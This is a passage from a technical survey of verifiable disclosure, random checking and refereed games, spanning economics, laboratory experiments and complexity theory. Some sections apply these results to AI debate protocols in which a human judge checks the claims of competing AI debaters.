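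Ben-Porath and colleagues use an example to show how much depends on the receiver's payoff. The sender is one of 1,000 types. Type 1,000 has probability 2/1001 and can prove nothing. Every other type has probability 1/1001 and can prove exactly which type she is. The receiver names a number, and the sender wants it to be as high as possible.

Suppose first that the receiver gets 1 for naming the type exactly and 0 otherwise. Type 1,000 is the most likely type and is always silent, so the receiver's best response to silence is always 1,000. Nobody then shows any evidence, and the receiver is right with probability 2/1001. If the receiver can commit to answering 0 after silence, types 1 to 999 prove their types, and it is right with probability 999/1001. It needs commitment because only type 1,000 is then silent, so after silence the receiver would want to answer 1,000 instead of 0.

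Suppose the receiver's loss is the square of its error, which makes its payoff concave. Answering 0 after silence is no longer the best rule. Raising the answer to 1 brings it closer to 1,000 and does not discourage anyone from showing evidence. Raising it to 2 leads type 1 to stay silent, but the smaller error on type 1,000 outweighs this. The receiver can continue until types 1 to 61 are silent together with type 1,000. The average of that group is 61.76, so types from 62 upwards prefer to show their evidence. Dye's model without commitment gives the same outcome.

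Ben-Porath and colleagues give a single condition that covers these cases. There must be a best commitment rule under which replies that are equally good for the sender are also equally good for the receiver. If such a rule exists and each side has finitely many strategies, the game without commitment has an equilibrium that gives the receiver the same payoff as the rule. Lipman sketches the proof.

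1. Call the rule γ* and the receiver's payoff from it V*. Restrict the sender to her best replies to γ*, let the receiver choose any rule, and take an equilibrium of this restricted game, in which the sender plays β and the receiver plays γ.
2. If γ* is itself a best response to β, then β and γ* form an equilibrium of the original game, and its payoff is V*.
3. If not, the receiver gets more than V* by playing γ against β. Let it commit to a mixture that uses γ with a tiny probability and γ* otherwise. For a small enough probability, β is still a best reply for the sender.
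4. The mixture would then give the receiver more than V*, which is impossible because V* is the most that any commitment can achieve.

The condition holds in every accept-or-reject problem where no sender is indifferent between the two outcomes. Each sender's best replies all give her the same chance of the outcome she prefers, so her choice among them does not affect the receiver's payoff. In the 1,000-type example, answering 0 to silence does not meet the condition because it is not quite the best rule. The receiver would do slightly better by answering 1,000 to silence one time in a thousand, since type 1 would still be willing to show her evidence.

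Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, generalized the condition and constructed a case where commitment helps because the types differ in how much they like each action. Type 1 can only stay silent, while type 2 can stay silent or prove who she is. With one admissible choice of numbers, the payoffs are:

| Action | Type 1: sender, receiver | Type 2: sender, receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
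| 2 | 2, 4 | 0.7, −0.1 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 1, −1 |

Let type 1 have probability 0.4. Without commitment, the receiver would respond to proof of type 2 with action 1, which is type 2's worst outcome, so she gains nothing by showing her evidence. The receiver's best choice is then action 2 every time, for an average payoff of 1.54. With commitment, the receiver can promise action 2 to anyone who proves she is type 2, and respond to silence with action 1 with probability 0.3 and action 3 with probability 0.7. Type 2 expects a payoff of 0.7 whether she shows her evidence or stays silent, so she is willing to show it, and the receiver's average payoff rises to 1.58. The unifying condition fails here because the receiver cares whether type 2 shows her evidence or stays silent.

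A receiver with several senders may also gain nothing from commitment. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a dean who has one job slot to give to a department, when each department can prove only its own value. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1], and department 1 has evidence with probability 0.5 and department 2 with probability 0.9. By the table above, the dean estimates department 1's value at 0.414 if it shows nothing, and department 2's at 0.240. The best rule gives the slot to department 1 unless department 2 proves a value above 0.414, in which case the slot goes to the department that proves the higher value. The rule favours department 1 because it is less likely to have evidence, so its silence is weaker evidence against it. The dean doesn't need to commit to this rule, because a dean who couldn't commit would make the same choice. Commitment does matter when the receiver has to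 pay to check claims, because a receiver that expects honest claims would rather not pay to check them.

Commitment can rule out worse equilibria even where it adds nothing to the best one. Hart and colleagues discuss a professor who may hold both an acceptance letter and a rejection letter. In one equilibrium he never shows anything, and the dean always pays the average. The dean ignores acceptance letters because he believes that anyone who shows one is probably hiding a rejection. Hart and colleagues exclude such equilibria by assuming that people lean slightly towards the truth. People reveal everything if hiding some of it earns them no more, and have a tiny chance of revealing everything even when hiding would earn them more. Every remaining equilibrium then gives the same payoffs as the best commitment.

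Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to remain silent. In the United States, a judge or jury may not draw adverse inferences from a defendant's refusal to provide information. In England, under a 1994 law, defendants are warned that it may harm their defence if they fail to mention something they later rely on in court. In the model, the inferences from silence are the same under the best rule as in equilibrium, so Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be allowed to draw them. They judge a court by how well its judgments fit the facts on average. Someone who wants to protect every innocent defendant with nothing to show needs a worst-case guarantee, and can accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion.

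### Silence in the laboratory

People are often less skeptical than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had senders decide whether to disclose private information to a receiver, and asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and those who withheld more acted in line with these beliefs.

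Even a few naive receivers can prevent full unraveling. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1] and every sender holds evidence, but a fraction f of receivers read silence as no news and estimate 1/2. The others correctly estimate the average value of silent senders. If a silent sender expects an average estimate of r, everyone below r stays silent, and the careful receivers estimate r/2. So r = f/2 + (1 − f)r/2, which gives r = f/(1 + f). If a quarter of receivers are naive, the bottom fifth of senders stay silent, because the average estimate they receive, 1/5, is higher than their true values.

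Disclosure can also be incomplete because senders don't think far enough ahead. An applicant with one good reference will show it only if she foresees that applicants with two or three will show theirs. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, tested whether senders fail to think that far ahead. They compared simultaneous with essentially sequential decisions, and high with low disclosure costs, in all four combinations. Sequential decisions and low costs each reduce the reasoning a sender has to do, and each increased disclosure. Disclosure was virtually complete when the two were combined.

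*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment with several attributes in which senders and receivers made different mistakes. Senders expected receivers to be more skeptical about undisclosed attributes, especially when the sender disclosed only one. Receivers did not become more skeptical, because they failed to see how a sender's decisions about different attributes were connected.

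Receivers' interpretation of silence also depends on what they would like to believe. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the hidden fact concerned the receiver's self-image or something neutral. Compared with the neutral setting, receivers were less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion threatened their self-image, but no more skeptical when it flattered them.

Some experiments do find that people draw the right conclusion from silence. Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon studied a game in which two players decide in turn whether to cooperate, and the second player can disclose her track record. Second players with good records disclosed them. First players correctly took non-disclosure as a sign of an uncooperative partner, and they cooperated less than half as often when they saw no record.

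Outside information can make silence harder to interpret. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal correlated with the sender's information. The more favourable the signal, the less senders disclosed and the higher receivers guessed after silence. Receivers could end up less informed than without the signal. The loss was greatest at intermediate correlations, where the signal was strong enough to change receivers' beliefs but too noisy to replace what senders no longer disclosed.

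## Checking one claim chosen at random

In the games so far, the sender decided what the receiver would see. Many receivers can also check a few facts themselves. An employer, for example, may have time to phone only one of a candidate's former bosses. Glazer and Rubinstein studied this situation in their 2004 paper on optimal rules of persuasion. The sender knows several facts, which they call aspects, and describes all of them in any way she likes. The receiver then checks at most one aspect, which it may pick at random, and accepts or rejects. The sender wants to be accepted whatever the facts are, and lying carries no penalty beyond rejection.

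### Three references and one phone call

Suppose the employer in the example of the three references has time to check only one. It should still hire if at least two of the three are good.

One fixed rule is to hire anyone who can show that reference 1 or reference 2 is good. Every deserving applicant passes, since two good references out of three always include the first or the second. Undeserving applicants of types 100 and 010 also pass, so the error probability is 2/8, or 1/4. No fixed rule does better. An employer who ignored the applicant and read only the first reference would do equally well, because it would be wrong only about 100 and 011.

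The employer can do better by asking the applicant to name two good references, tossing a coin to decide which one to check, and hiring her if it is good. Deserving applicants always get the job. An applicant with one good reference has to name a bad one as well, so she gets the job half the time. An applicant with none never gets it. The employer therefore errs only when the applicant has exactly one good reference, which is true of three of the eight combinations, and is wrong half the time in those cases. The error probability is 3/16.

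The coin toss also improves the worst case. Both rules are complete, but under the fixed rule an undeserving applicant of type 100 always gets the job, while under the coin toss no undeserving applicant gets it with probability above 1/2.

### The L-principle

To show that 3/16 is the lowest possible error probability, Glazer and Rubinstein used a bound on groups of three types. An *L* consists of a deserving type x and two undeserving types y and z, where y differs from x in one aspect only and z differs from x in one other aspect only. The types 110, 010 and 100 form an L. Let e(t) be the probability that the receiver makes the wrong decision about type t. The *L-principle* states that under any rule

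e(x) + e(y) + e(z) ≥ 1.

To prove it, let m be the best message for x. Every outcome of the receiver's randomization after m produces an error about at least one of the three types. If the receiver rejects x, that is an error about x. If it accepts x, it has looked at no more than one aspect, and at least one of y and z has the same value there as x, so the receiver would wrongly have accepted that type too if it had sent m. The error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1. If y or z has a better message than m, the sum only increases.

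The three references contain three L's:

e(110) + e(100) + e(010) ≥ 1
e(101) + e(100) + e(001) ≥ 1
e(011) + e(010) + e(001) ≥ 1

Each type with one good reference appears in two of these inequalities, and each type with two good references appears in one. Adding them up gives

[e(110) + e(101) + e(011)] + 2[e(100) + e(010) + e(001)] ≥ 3.

The eight error probabilities must therefore sum to at least 3/2, and the coin toss achieves this bound. Under a fixed rule each probability is 0 or 1, so their sum is a whole number and must be at least 2.

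As shown earlier, the bound is stronger when the sender picks the evidence, because the errors about x and a single undeserving type add up to at least 1. A random check lets y and z split the error. With the references, 100 splits one error with 010 and another with 001, and the same half counts towards both. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, note that a 2014 paper by Sher covers both problems with one linear program. Adding a whole-number constraint to the program for random checks gives the program for presented evidence.

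### The best rule

With two aspects and finitely many types, finding the receiver's best rule is itself a linear program. If p(t) is the prior probability of type t, the task is to choose the numbers e(t) so as to

minimize Σ p(t)e(t), subject to e(x) + e(y) + e(z) ≥ 1 for every L, and e(t) ≥ 0 for every t.

The L-principle implies that no rule can have a lower error probability than the solution to the program. Glazer and Rubinstein constructed a rule that matches it. When the sender claims to be a deserving type x, the receiver rejects the claim outright with probability e(x). Otherwise, the receiver checks one aspect and accepts if the claim about that aspect is true. The probability of checking aspect 1 must not exceed e(t) for any undeserving type t that has the same first value as x, and the same limit applies to aspect 2 for types that share x's second value. An undeserving type t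 that claims to be x therefore succeeds with probability at most e(t). The program's constraints ensure that, within these limits, the probabilities of rejecting outright, checking aspect 1 and checking aspect 2 can add up to 1.

The mathematician Noga Alon proved that the program always has a solution in which every e(t) is 0, 1/2 or 1. The receiver therefore never needs more than a fair coin. For each claim, it marks each side of the coin with one of three instructions: reject, check aspect 1, or check aspect 2. If both sides carry the same instruction, the rule is fixed.

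With two aspects, the error probability never has to exceed 1/3. If a fraction δ of senders deserve acceptance, rejecting everyone gives an error probability of δ, and checking a random aspect of every claim gives at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/3.

How much the coin helps depends on the claim. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and a judge can investigate only one of them. Each witness gives one of ten equally likely accounts. Learning one account reveals nothing about whether the two differ, but the judge can make the lawyer state both accounts and then toss a coin to choose which one to check. If the witnesses agree, at least one of the lawyer's statements is false, and the check exposes the lie half the time. The judge errs with probability 5%, compared with 9% under the best fixed rule. If the lawyer instead has to show that the witnesses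 agree, no check helps, and the judge does best to reject every claim.

In other cases, random checking makes things worse. Suppose a candidate has two test scores, each uniform on [0,1], and deserves acceptance if they add up to at least 1. Checking one score chosen at random gives an error probability of 1/4. The best rule is deterministic and accepts anyone who can show a score of at least 2/3, which reduces the error probability to 1/6.

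### Whether the receiver will follow the rule

The message may give the receiver a reason to abandon the rule. Suppose the employer hears that references 1 and 2 are good. Type 110 applicants always say this. Type 111 applicants say it a third of the time if they name a pair at random, and types 100 and 010 say it half the time if they add a bad reference at random. Applicants with no good reference have no chance and say nothing. If the employer checks reference 1 and finds it good, the odds that the applicant deserves the job are 1 + 1/3 to 1/2, or 8 to 3, so it wants to hire her. If reference 1 is bad, she must be type 010. The same reasoning applies to reference 2, so the employer is willing to choose between them by coin toss. Checking reference 3 instead would double the employer's probability of error.

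Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the best rule is credible in this sense for any problem with two aspects and finitely many types. They derived the sender's strategy from the dual of their linear program. The dual gives each L a weight and maximizes the total weight, provided that the L's containing any type t have a combined weight of at most p(t). The weights determine how often each undeserving type imitates the deserving type in its L, so that a claim that survives the check is still believable.

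Ball and Gao also assumed no commitment, but asked when talking helps the sender. Their seller has a product with N attributes, each good or bad. She names the k best without saying whether they are good, and the buyer checks one of those k at random and buys if it is good. A seller with g good attributes then sells with probability min(g, k)/k. Ball and Gao proved that the seller can gain from talking only if an equilibrium of this kind is better for her than saying nothing. In the example of the three references, k has to be 2. If the applicant named only her best reference, the employer would rather check one of the others, and she would no longer want to name the best one.

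### Why the check has to be unpredictable

In their paper on the pragmatics of persuasion, Glazer and Rubinstein call this kind of randomization "a verification device". Suppose the employer always checks the first reference the applicant names. An applicant of type 100 can then say that references 1 and 2 are good, but her statement about reference 2 is cheap talk. If the sender knows which aspect the receiver will check after each message, choosing a message amounts to choosing which aspect to show. The exchange becomes a disclosure game in which each message proves one fact, and the sender succeeds exactly when she has a fact on the receiver's list. If the employer instead tosses a coin to decide which reference to check, the applicant has to make both statements before she knows which one will be checked, so the employer can use both statements while making only one phone call.

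A standard theorem about interactive proofs rests on the same idea. If the verifier tosses no coins, interaction adds nothing, and the verifier can decide only problems in NP. The prover can work out every question in advance, so it can send the whole conversation as a single string. The verifier runs its program on the prover's answers, confirms that it would have asked these questions, and accepts if the conversation ends in acceptance. Every true claim has an accepting conversation, and no false claim does, because without coins the verifier either always or never accepts a given set of answers, and soundness rules out always accepting a false claim. The string has polynomial length, since the verifier runs in polynomial time, so it is an NP witness. Conversely, sending an NP witness is an interactive proof with one message.

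When the verifier can toss coins, interactive proofs can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Most researchers believe this class is much larger than NP. The prover may see each coin toss, as Merlin does in Babai's version, but only after giving its earlier answers. Similarly, the employer can toss its coin in front of the applicant once she has named her two references.

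Complexity theorists have taken random checking further with *probabilistically checkable proofs*, in which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits of a long written proof. In Goldwasser's definition, the verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with probability below 1/2. The *PCP theorem*, which Madhu Sudan and four co-authors proved in the 1990s, states that every problem in NP has proofs that the verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. If an ordinary proof has one false line in a thousand, checking a random line finds it with probability only 1/1000. The PCP construction rewrites the witness in a form similar to an error-correcting code, so that a supposed proof of a false claim contains errors in many places.

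### How far one check can reach

An applicant cannot rewrite her references as an error-correcting code. Without such encoding, how likely one random check is to expose a false claim depends on how many of the supporting statements must be false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose someone lists two thirds of the papers as meeting that standard. If the assumption is not justified, at least a sixth of all the papers must be on her list falsely, so a random paper from the list exposes her with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

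*Fractional block sensitivity* expresses this as a number. The term comes from query complexity, the study of how many positions of an input an algorithm has to read. Let f be the function that turns n yes-or-no answers into an overall answer, and let z be the list of answers the sender gives. A set of positions B is a *sensitive block* if reversing all the answers in B changes f(z). When the sender's overall claim is false, the positions where she lied form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the result. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight that one can place on sensitive blocks without any position carrying more than 1:

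ρ = max Σ w(B), subject to w(B) ≥ 0 and, for every position i, a total weight of at most 1 on the blocks that contain i.

By linear programming duality, the same number is the solution of a minimization:

ρ = min Σ t(i), subject to t(i) ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, a sum of t(i) over B of at least 1.

If the receiver checks position i with probability t(i)/ρ, it hits every sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. No other way of choosing the position can guarantee more. To see this, suppose a liar picks the block B with probability w(B)/ρ. Each position then lies in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ, so the receiver finds the lie with at most this probability, whichever position it checks. Therefore, however the receiver chooses the position, there is some sensitive block that it hits with probability at most 1/ρ.

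| Claim | ρ | Chance of a catch that the best single check guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 on the list | 66/17, about 3.9 | 26% |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 on the list | 50 | 2% |
| All of n statements are true | n | 1/n |
| At least two good references, claiming 110 | 2 | 50% |
| At least two good references, claiming 111 | 3/2 | 67% |

The last row suggests a stricter rule, under which the employer would require every applicant to claim three good references. An undeserving applicant would then be lying about at least two of them, so checking one at random would catch her at least two times in three. But applicants with exactly two good references would have to lie about the other one and would lose the job a third of the time, which would bring the overall error probability back up to 1/4. Li and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their protocol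 for AI debate. A debater loses automatically if the sensitivity of her argument exceeds a fixed limit, so the protocol cannot establish true claims for which every available argument is too sensitive.

### An L is a claim with two sensitive positions

The L-principle and fractional block sensitivity are closely related. Neither Glazer and Rubinstein nor Li and colleagues state the connection, and the following derivation comes from neither paper.

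Take an L with types x, y and z, and suppose the sender claims to be x. Let i be the aspect in which y differs from x, and j the aspect in which z differs from x. Since y and z are undeserving, {i} and {j} are both sensitive blocks. (If aspects can take more than two values, a block counts as sensitive when some undeserving type differs from x in exactly those aspects.) The two blocks do not overlap, so each can have weight 1, and ρ is at least 2. So however the receiver chooses one check, for at least one of the two lies the probability of catching it is at most 1/2.

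This also gives the L-principle for any receiver that always accepts x when x tells the truth, so that e(x) = 0. Since the probabilities of checking i and j add up to at most 1, the probabilities that y and z escape add up to at least 1, so e(y) + e(z) ≥ 1. The general principle also covers receivers that sometimes reject x.

The same argument works for more than two positions. If a job requires ten good references, each of them is a sensitive block, so ρ is at least 10. Some applicant with only nine good references will be accepted at least nine times in ten, however the employer chooses the one reference to check.

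### Repetition and fines

Complexity theorists rarely worry about a catch probability of 1/4, because the verifier can repeat the check. If the list contains two thirds of the papers, eleven independent checks expose a false majority with more than 95% probability, however many papers there are. If the list contains 50 of 99 papers, the receiver would need to check 48 of those 50 to be equally sure.

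More repetitions are needed when the statements rest on further statements. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an opposing debater picks one statement at random with the probabilities t(i)/ρ, then one of the statements beneath it, and so on for d levels. A human judge checks the last one. If the original claim is false, this finds a false statement with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of repetitions has to grow in proportion to ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the probability is at least 1/64, even if each claim rests on 99 statements and the bottom level therefore has 99³, or about 970,000. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer than ρᵈ questions if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them.

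An employer with time for only one phone call cannot repeat the check, but a fine can have the same effect. By the earlier condition for deterring fakes, if a lie is caught with probability 1/ρ, the fine must be at least ρ − 1 times the value of the job. For the three references, a fine equal to the value of the job is enough. For the list of 50 papers, the fine would have to be 49 times what the sender hopes to gain. A large enough fine deters every undeserving applicant from lying, which lowers the error probability from 3/16 to 0 with the same phone call and coin toss.

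### When one check reveals everything

A sender may have something to lose even if the receiver can't impose fines. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver finally believes about her. In the paper's main example, a firm can test a programmer's skill in either maths or coding, and the programmer wants the firm to think that the sum of the two skills is as high as possible. The firm asks the programmer what share of the sum is maths skill, then gives the maths test with probability equal to the reported share.

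If a programmer has 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding, the honest answer is 3/4. If the firm then tests maths and finds 0.6, it infers 0.2 in coding, and if it tests coding and finds 0.2, it infers 0.6 in maths. If the programmer says 1/2 instead, half the time the firm sees 0.6 in maths and infers a total of 1.2, and the other half it sees 0.2 in coding and infers 0.4. The average is 0.8, the true total. No answer gives a higher average than the truth, so the firm can learn both skills from one test. It needs no prior, and it doesn't need to commit itself, because after an honest answer it expects to reach the same conclusion from either test.

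Suppose the applicant with three references wants a wage equal to the number of good ones, instead of a job at a fixed wage. The employer checks one of the references she claims are good, each with equal probability, and pays nothing if it is bad. An applicant of type 100 who claims 110 gets a wage of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1, the same as she would earn by telling the truth. An applicant of type 110 who claims 111 gets 3 two times out of three, for an average of 2, which is again her honest wage. The random check is the same as before, but a liar now risks losing a wage she could have earned honestly, which works like a fine.

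Carroll and Egorov give an exact condition for this to work. Let V(a) be the sender's payoff when the receiver believes her type is a, with V = 0 for the worst type. For any set S of aspects, let a|S be the type that has the same values as a in S and the lowest value everywhere else. The receiver can learn everything from one check exactly when, for every type a,

V(a) ≤ Σ λ(S)V(a|S)

for all nonnegative weights λ(S) such that, for each aspect, the sets containing it have a total weight of 1. With two skills, this means that having both can be worth no more than the sum of what each is worth alone. The condition always holds if each skill adds less to the payoff the more the sender has of the others, and it always fails if each adds more.

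It also fails for any L in which the sender has nothing to lose. If two good references get the sender a job and one does not, V(110) = 1, but V(100) and V(010) are both 0. To deter both types from claiming 110, the employer would have to check both references with certainty. A receiver who can also choose the payments has more freedom. Carroll and Egorov cite work by Azar and Micali (2018), in which the receiver designs the rewards and can elicit an approximately true answer by verifying a single component.

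### An experiment on who chooses the check

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested this kind of game with 540 participants at the University of Nottingham. Each sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were. In some sessions a hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11, and in others if they added up to at least 9. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. In one version the receiver saw neither card, in another the sender chose one card to reveal, and in a third the receiver chose which card to see.

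| Average points per round for receivers | Sum of at least 11 | Sum of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No card visible | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Sender chooses the card | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Receiver chooses the card | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Best equilibrium with one visible card | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Seeing one card helped receivers a great deal, but who chose the card made no significant difference. The theory predicts this, because randomizing has no advantage when there are two aspects and the claim is that their sum is high enough. For a threshold of 11, the receiver's best equilibrium strategy is to accept every hand with a card of at least 7, and the sender is willing to show such a card. The experiment therefore does not test cases like the three references, where an unpredictable check should work better than evidence the sender selects.

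Most senders with bad hands lied, as expected when lying carries no penalty. With the threshold of 11, they reported their cards truthfully only about 20% of the time in the two versions with a visible card. Senders who could choose which card to show revealed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers who could choose which card to see behaved more like auditors, checking the higher claim only 65% of the time and nearly always rejecting a sender they had caught lying. Otherwise they usually accepted, even when the card they saw was low.

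Receivers lost some points by checking at random. Burdea and colleagues calculated what various strategies would have earned against the senders' actual behaviour. A receiver who checked a random card and accepted every claim of a good hand that the check didn't contradict would have earned 0.79 points per round. One who checked the card with the higher claimed value, and accepted only if the sender claimed a good hand and the card was as reported and at least 7, would have earned 0.85.

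## Letting an opponent choose the claim to check

If an applicant says two references are good but only one is, an employer who tosses a coin to choose which one to phone catches her only half the time, because the employer doesn't know which claim is false. Suppose a rival for the job does know and wants her rejected. The applicant names two references as good, the rival picks one, and the employer phones that one and hires her if it is good.

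A deserving applicant names two good references, so she gets the job whichever one the rival picks to be checked. An undeserving applicant has to name at least one bad reference, and the rival picks that one. The error probability falls from 3/16 to 0, still with a single phone call.

The employer does not have to believe the rival, whose choice of claim is cheap talk that only suggests where to look. A false accusation can't hurt a deserving applicant because the employer's phone call will confirm her claim.

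The L-principle doesn't apply here because the rival's choice of what to check depends on the truth. The proof relied on the employer's check depending only on the message and the coin, so that a check which exposes type 010 behind the claim "1 and 2 are good" misses type 100. The rival points to reference 1 if the applicant is type 010 and to reference 2 if she is type 100. For the same reason, it no longer matters how many positions the claim is sensitive to. If a job requires ten good references, a random check may catch an applicant with nine good ones only one time in ten, while an informed rival catches her every time.

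### Claims without a short witness

An opponent can also help settle claims that no short message could prove. A prover has to show all n positions to certify that a list of n bits contains no 1, but an opponent can refute a false claim by naming one position that holds a 1. In the protocol, one party claims that there is no 1, the other names a position, and the verifier reads it. The verifier rejects the claim if it finds a 1 and accepts it otherwise.

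The same method works for unsatisfiable formulas, even though no one has found a kind of short witness that covers all of them. A satisfying assignment would refute the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable, so the verifier accepts the claim if an opponent who wants to refute it doesn't send one.

This is an inference from silence, like the one in *State v. Simons*, and its reliability depends on how likely the opponent is to find a refutation when one exists. If half of all such claims are false and the opponent finds a refutation of a false claim with probability q, then a claim he doesn't refute is still false with probability (1 − q)/(2 − q). That is 0 for q = 1, about 9% for q = 0.9 and 33% for q = 0.5. Complexity theorists assume q = 1, so they don't need this calculation.

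### Two lawyers and one document

Economists reached a similar result with an opponent who has very little hard evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an example based on one by Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi. Lawyer 2's client has caused damages d to lawyer 1's client. Lawyer 1 wants the judge to think d is large, and lawyer 2 wants him to think it is small. Both lawyers know d, but only lawyer 2 has evidence. For each false value of d, she has a document proving that d is not that value, but she can show only one document.

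A lawyer on her own could tell the judge almost nothing, because one document still leaves 999 of 1,000 possible levels. But suppose lawyer 1 first claims a level d₁, and lawyer 2 then shows a document and claims a level d₂. If the document disproves d₁, the judge accepts d₂. Otherwise, the judge accepts d₁.

If lawyer 1 claims the true level, no document can disprove it, so the judge rules correctly. If she claims more, lawyer 2 disproves the claim and names the lowest level she can. If lawyer 1 claims less, she cannot end up with more than she claimed. She therefore does best by telling the truth. After a refutation, the judge would usually be wrong to trust d₂, since lawyer 2 would understate the damages, but no refutation occurs in equilibrium. The judge doesn't need to know the range of possible damages or which lawyer wants which outcome. The same rule would work if the lawyers swapped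 interests.

Lipman notes that the judge cannot learn d if the lawyers move simultaneously rather than in turn. For example, suppose neither lawyer randomizes and damages are £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000. When the true level is £10,000, lawyer 2's document can rule out only one of the higher levels, say £20,000. Lawyer 1 can send whatever she would have sent if damages were £30,000. The judge would see the same messages if damages were £30,000 and lawyer 2 behaved as if they were £10,000, because the document ruling out £20,000 exists in that case too. No award can discourage both bluffs, because the judge must award at most £10,000 to discourage lawyer 1's and at least £30,000 to discourage lawyer 2's.

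Lipman and Seppi wrote *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992) with trials, lobbying, political debates and corporate proxy contests in mind. The published version, *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for "robust inference rules", which lead a decision maker to the truth even if he knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If he knows only that those preferences conflict, surprisingly little provability is enough for him to learn the truth.

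### When competition can replace skepticism

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1985, published in a journal in 1986) asks when competition reveals the facts if everyone can prove everything. A sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition, because unraveling already works with one sender. For a less sophisticated or less informed decision maker, competition is not enough in general, but it can replace both skill and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition for full revelation is that in each state, some sender wants that state to be known.

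Suppose a product's value is uniform on [0,1] and a naive buyer treats silence as no news, estimating the value at 1/2. A lone seller would hide every value below 1/2. If a competitor can prove the same value and wants the estimate to be low, the seller shows every value above 1/2 and the competitor shows every value below it, so the buyer always learns the truth. If the second party is instead another seller of the same product, both hide the low values and the buyer learns no more than from one seller.

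A second party can even reduce disclosure. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two people on a team each want the receiver to think highly of them, and the only possible disclosure reveals both of their values. If either can disclose alone, both values are disclosed, but if both must agree, each can block a disclosure that would make her look worse than silence. With independent values uniform on [0,1], in one equilibrium each agrees only if her own value exceeds t, the receiver's estimate of it after silence. Here t satisfies t² − 3t + 1 = 0, so t is about 0.38, and both agree only 38% of the time.

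### Refereed games and their power

In complexity theory, the idea of two players arguing before a referee is older than interactive proofs. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) traces it to the alternating machines of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. Two players with unlimited computing power take turns writing strings, one arguing for yes and the other for no. After polynomially many rounds, a polynomial-time referee reads the whole transcript and picks the winner. Such games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

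Each "there is" in a logical statement corresponds to a turn for the player arguing yes, and each "for every" to a turn for the player arguing no. In "for every bit y there is a bit x that differs from it", the no player picks y first, and the yes player wins by picking the other bit. In "there is a bit x that differs from every bit y", the yes player has to pick x first, and the no player wins by copying it. An NP witness is the special case in which only the yes player moves.

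Irving and colleagues used this result to show that AI debate, with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge, can answer any question in PSPACE. One of their examples is counting primes by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

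| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and then tests whether 15 is prime. If two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, so an opponent who always picks a false count will catch Alice. A dispute over all numbers below 2ⁿ takes only n halvings.

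Interactive proofs can also reach PSPACE with a single prover and a verifier who tosses coins, so random moves can replace those of a strategic opponent. But the proof of this result relies on an exact mathematical description of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate that the result is false for computations that consult a black box, such as a judgment oracle. The halving argument still works for these computations because the judge needs to query the black box only once.

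Opponents also add power if the referee can talk to each of them privately, as in the refereed games of Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) reports that Feige and Kilian showed that a referee with one round of private questions can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the referee can decide exactly those in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Most researchers believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts that Koller and Megiddo had already proved that such games can't decide any problem outside EXP.

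### Cross-examination

In these games the referee may have to read a long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of it a judge needs to read when the debaters may write as much as they like. They defined the *debate query complexity* of a yes-no function as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, a judge can read and still decide every debate correctly.

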